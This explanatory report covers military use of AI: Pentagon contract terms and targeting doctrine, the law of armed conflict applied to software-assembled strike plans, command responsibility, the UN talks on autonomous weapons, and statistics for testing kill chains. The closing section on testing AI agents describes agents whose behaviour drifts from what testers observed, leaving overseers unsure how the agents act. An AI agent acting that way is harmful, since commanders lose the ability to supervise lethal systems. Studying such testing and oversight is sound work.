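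Contracts were to let the military put AI models to "any lawful use", a phrase quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This removes the supplier's own terms as a possible limit. The Pentagon later took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If suppliers cannot set limits, limits on military use depend more on the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

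Some of those rules are moving towards more autonomy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. The new version predicts a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, since the disputed passages are about the future.

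The Pentagon also has guidelines for responsible AI, but project teams follow them unevenly. GAO questioned officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding. KJZZ reports that the office responsible for education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the uncertainty about monitoring matters, particularly for software that acts too fast for anyone to approve its actions.

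### How the law of armed conflict applies to an assembled plan

Existing law covers autonomous weapons even without a special treaty, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. It contains three main rules on attacks:

- Distinction: forces may attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
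- Precautions: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to reduce the harm to civilians, and must call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

These rules assume that someone judges the facts. When software assembles a plan from many units' data, those facts may be spread across units whose crews never speak to each other.

For example, a drone's camera sees a truck, and another unit detects a military radio signal nearby. The software combines the two reports and tells the lieutenant that the truck is 95% likely to be a missile launcher. That figure assumes the signal came from the truck. If there is a 20% chance that it came from another vehicle, and the truck on its own would have only a 30% chance of being a launcher, the real figure is

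0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82

The law does not set a minimum percentage. But the lieutenant cannot properly verify the target if the screen does not show the assumption that connects the two reports. She could use the drone to look for an antenna, which might take a minute.

Information about civilians also goes out of date. A road that is empty at two in the morning may hold a market at eight. The software therefore needs to record when someone last checked the area for civilians, and to request another check before a missile arrives six hours after the first. A plan that combines a recent report on the target with an old report on its surroundings can look more current than it is.

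Human staffs have made similar mistakes. In May 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the US government, the CIA was trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency but marked the wrong building, and officers then checked the target against databases that still listed the embassy's old address. China rejected this explanation. If it is true, the extra checks added little because the databases shared an error. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope AI could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to examine. A source outside the military network could reveal an error that all the military's databases share.

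Planning software could also make the duty to take precautions more demanding. Commanders must choose feasible methods that reduce civilian harm. A staff with 20 minutes may have time to consider only an airstrike on the radar. If software can show in seconds that jamming would protect the transport equally well, the commander may have to choose jamming because it is less harmful. A ranking that leaves jamming off the officer's screen creates a legal problem as well as a military one.

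Proportionality is the hardest rule to turn into software. A programmer could subtract a penalty for each expected civilian death from the value of a target. If a target is worth 10 and an attack would probably kill two civilians, the software approves the attack with a penalty of 4 per death and rejects it with a penalty of 6. But there is no accepted way to set the penalty, and the advantage of destroying a radar changes during the battle. Whoever sets the penalty has made much of the legal judgement in advance, perhaps without realising it. A cap on expected civilian deaths is easier to defend. In past wars, US commanders required more senior approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians.

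Approving strikes separately can also hide their total effect. Suppose the software proposes 40 strikes in one operation, each with a 10% chance of killing three civilians. Each strike will probably kill no civilians, so an officer reviewing them one by one may approve them all. Together they can be expected to kill 12. Several NATO countries hold that the military advantage should be judged over the attack as a whole. On that view, civilian harm should be judged the same way, and the software should show a running total of expected deaths.

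### Who is responsible for a mistake

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to software, which cannot commit a crime. If the software attacks a civilian truck because of several small, honest errors by different units, there may be no crime for a commander to have prevented. The state would still be responsible for violating the law, but a court might find no individual guilty.

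Military authorities can hold a commander to account without a criminal conviction. The revised targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use. An admiral could therefore lose command for using software carelessly. This rule gives commanders a reason to demand reliable software, but it would be unfair if they could not check the software or refuse to use it.

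What commanders know is likely to matter most in such cases. An admiral with no reason to suspect a fault is in a very different position from one who changed nothing after reading a review showing that a tenth of the targets were wrong. Investigators would need a record of what each unit reported, how the software combined the reports, what the officer saw and who approved the attack. The force has to keep this record as units move between groups, or each commander may have only part of it.

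### The UN talks and other countries' policies

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that the members gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

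According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, even though both sides in its war with Russia are automating their drones.

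The Red Cross wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty might still not cover most planning software, because governments could have an officer approve each plan, however briefly.

In papers for the same talks, China defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that few would qualify: they must be lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond human expectations. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons and still build a force that software manages almost entirely, as long as someone could switch it off.

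Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is about as flexible as the American phrase. The British defence ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI apply more widely, to AI across the armed forces, including software that only gives advice.

### Why approving the parts does not approve the combination

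Suppose a navy tests a drone that dives to low altitude to get out of range when an enemy jams it. It also tests an escort whose software treats any fast, low object without a valid identification signal as a missile. Both systems pass. When the enemy jams the drone near the escort, the drone dives, its identification signal fails to get through, and the escort shoots it down. Neither system has malfunctioned, and no test of either one alone would have revealed the problem.

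Reusing earlier approvals saves time but can miss such conflicts. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on drone defences. If one part of the US military has cleared a component or configuration, others facing the same threat must use that paperwork to speed up their own approvals. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This is sensible for two bases that use identical equipment in the same way. For a force that keeps changing, the rule's effect depends largely on whether connecting a cleared radar to a different weapon counts as a material change.

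Testing every combination would take a very long time. If a combination fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives approximately

p = 3 / n

Under the rule of three, testers can be 95% confident that a combination fails no more than about 1% of the time if it gets through 300 trials without failing. The 26-element force has 480 possible kill chains, so testing each one separately would take 480 × 300 = 144,000 trials. A test range that ran ten live trials a day would need nearly 40 years to finish.

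Even then, some bad combinations would pass. If all 480 failed 1% of the time, about 24 would get through 300 trials each without a failure. A 1% limit is also not very strict for a force that may carry out thousands of attacks. Lowering it to 0.1% would take ten times as many trials.

### Ways to test fewer combinations

Testers could instead run 300 trials in total, choosing a chain at random each time. If no trial failed, they could be confident that the force as a whole would fail no more than about 1% of the time, as long as commanders used the chains equally often. But a single chain that always failed would have a 53% chance of never being tested.

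Choosing the chains deliberately works better. Many faults arise between two elements, such as a radar whose data is too slow for a particular missile. Ten sensors and 12 weapons make 120 sensor-weapon pairs. Testers can cover every pair with 120 chains, and by rotating the four command nodes among those chains they can also cover every pairing of a command node with a sensor or a weapon. At 300 trials per chain, this takes 36,000 trials, a quarter of the number needed to test every chain. A fault that occurs only with one particular combination of sensor, command node and weapon would still have a 75% chance of going untested.

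Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. A hundred computers, each running one trial a minute, could finish all 144,000 in a day. But if the simulation's designers do not know that the drone dives when jammed, no number of runs will show the escort shooting it down. Live trials are therefore most useful for checking whether the simulation predicts what happens, particularly in rare and difficult conditions.

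Commanders can also limit which chains the software may use. If they allow only 30 of the 480, full testing takes 9,000 trials, or about two and a half years at ten a day, but the force loses some of its ability to surprise an enemy. A compromise would let the software use tested chains freely but require an officer's approval for any other. In a crisis, the officer would at least know that part of the plan was untested.

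Monitoring can find faults that testing missed, but slowly. If a force uses a chain ten times a week and the chain fails 1% of the time, the first failure will come after ten weeks on average. In a short war there may be no failures to learn from, or they may all come at once because the enemy has found a weakness.

After every update, testers must decide how much to test again. Directive 3000.09 requires regression testing after software changes, which means rerunning earlier tests to check that the changes have not broken anything. If the military replaced its language model every 30 days, running 300 trials on just one of the 480 combinations would take ten trials a day. Testers can reduce the work if they know which parts an update affects, but this is hard to know with a new language model. The June memorandum is at least meant to stop suppliers from materially changing a system without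 the government's knowledge and approval, so testers should know about such updates in advance.

The same memorandum called for standard testing methods by 3 October 2026 and for a plan that included an AI test range. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would give a new robotics command its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review. A single command could test equipment from different services together more easily than the services can now, but it would also be judging equipment that it was under pressure to field.

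### Testing AI agents

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. AI agents can break this assumption because they remember earlier tasks and choose their own tools and sources of information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that agents weaken. The assumptions fall into four groups: that testers can specify what a system may do, that it stays stable, that results for its parts carry over to the whole, and that people can supervise it.

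An agent that plans air defence might check the weather before assigning aircraft in all 300 trials, then stop a month later because its memory has filled with reports of clear skies. The test results would no longer describe the agent's behaviour, even though nobody had changed the software. Testers also have to examine every step that led to a plan, since the agent may have reached a good answer using a source that will be wrong next time. When several agents work together, their plans can each be valid but conflict, for instance by sending the same tanker to two places.

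Richard and colleagues argue that evidence from testing cannot support a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe for managing battles, but could support narrower ones as testing methods mature. For example, testers might claim that, in one sea area and with 12 named types of weapon, an agent never assigns a weapon to a target beyond the weapon's range. A simple program could enforce that limit by rejecting any order that breaks it, whatever the agent's reasoning. Testers could also run the same problem many times to measure how much the agent's plans vary.

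They would also set conditions under which the evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The claim about weapon ranges might lapse after 90 days, or as soon as the force adds a new weapon or the supplier changes the model. Commanders would then have to keep renewing approval to use the agent. This suits a force that keeps changing, but approval could lapse in the middle of a campaign, when commanders would be under great pressure to extend it without new tests.

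Richard and colleagues did not assess methods for testing whether people can supervise such agents. That would require experiments with human operators. Testers would first need to know how consistently the agents behave, because operators can learn when to rely on an agent only if its performance is reasonably steady.
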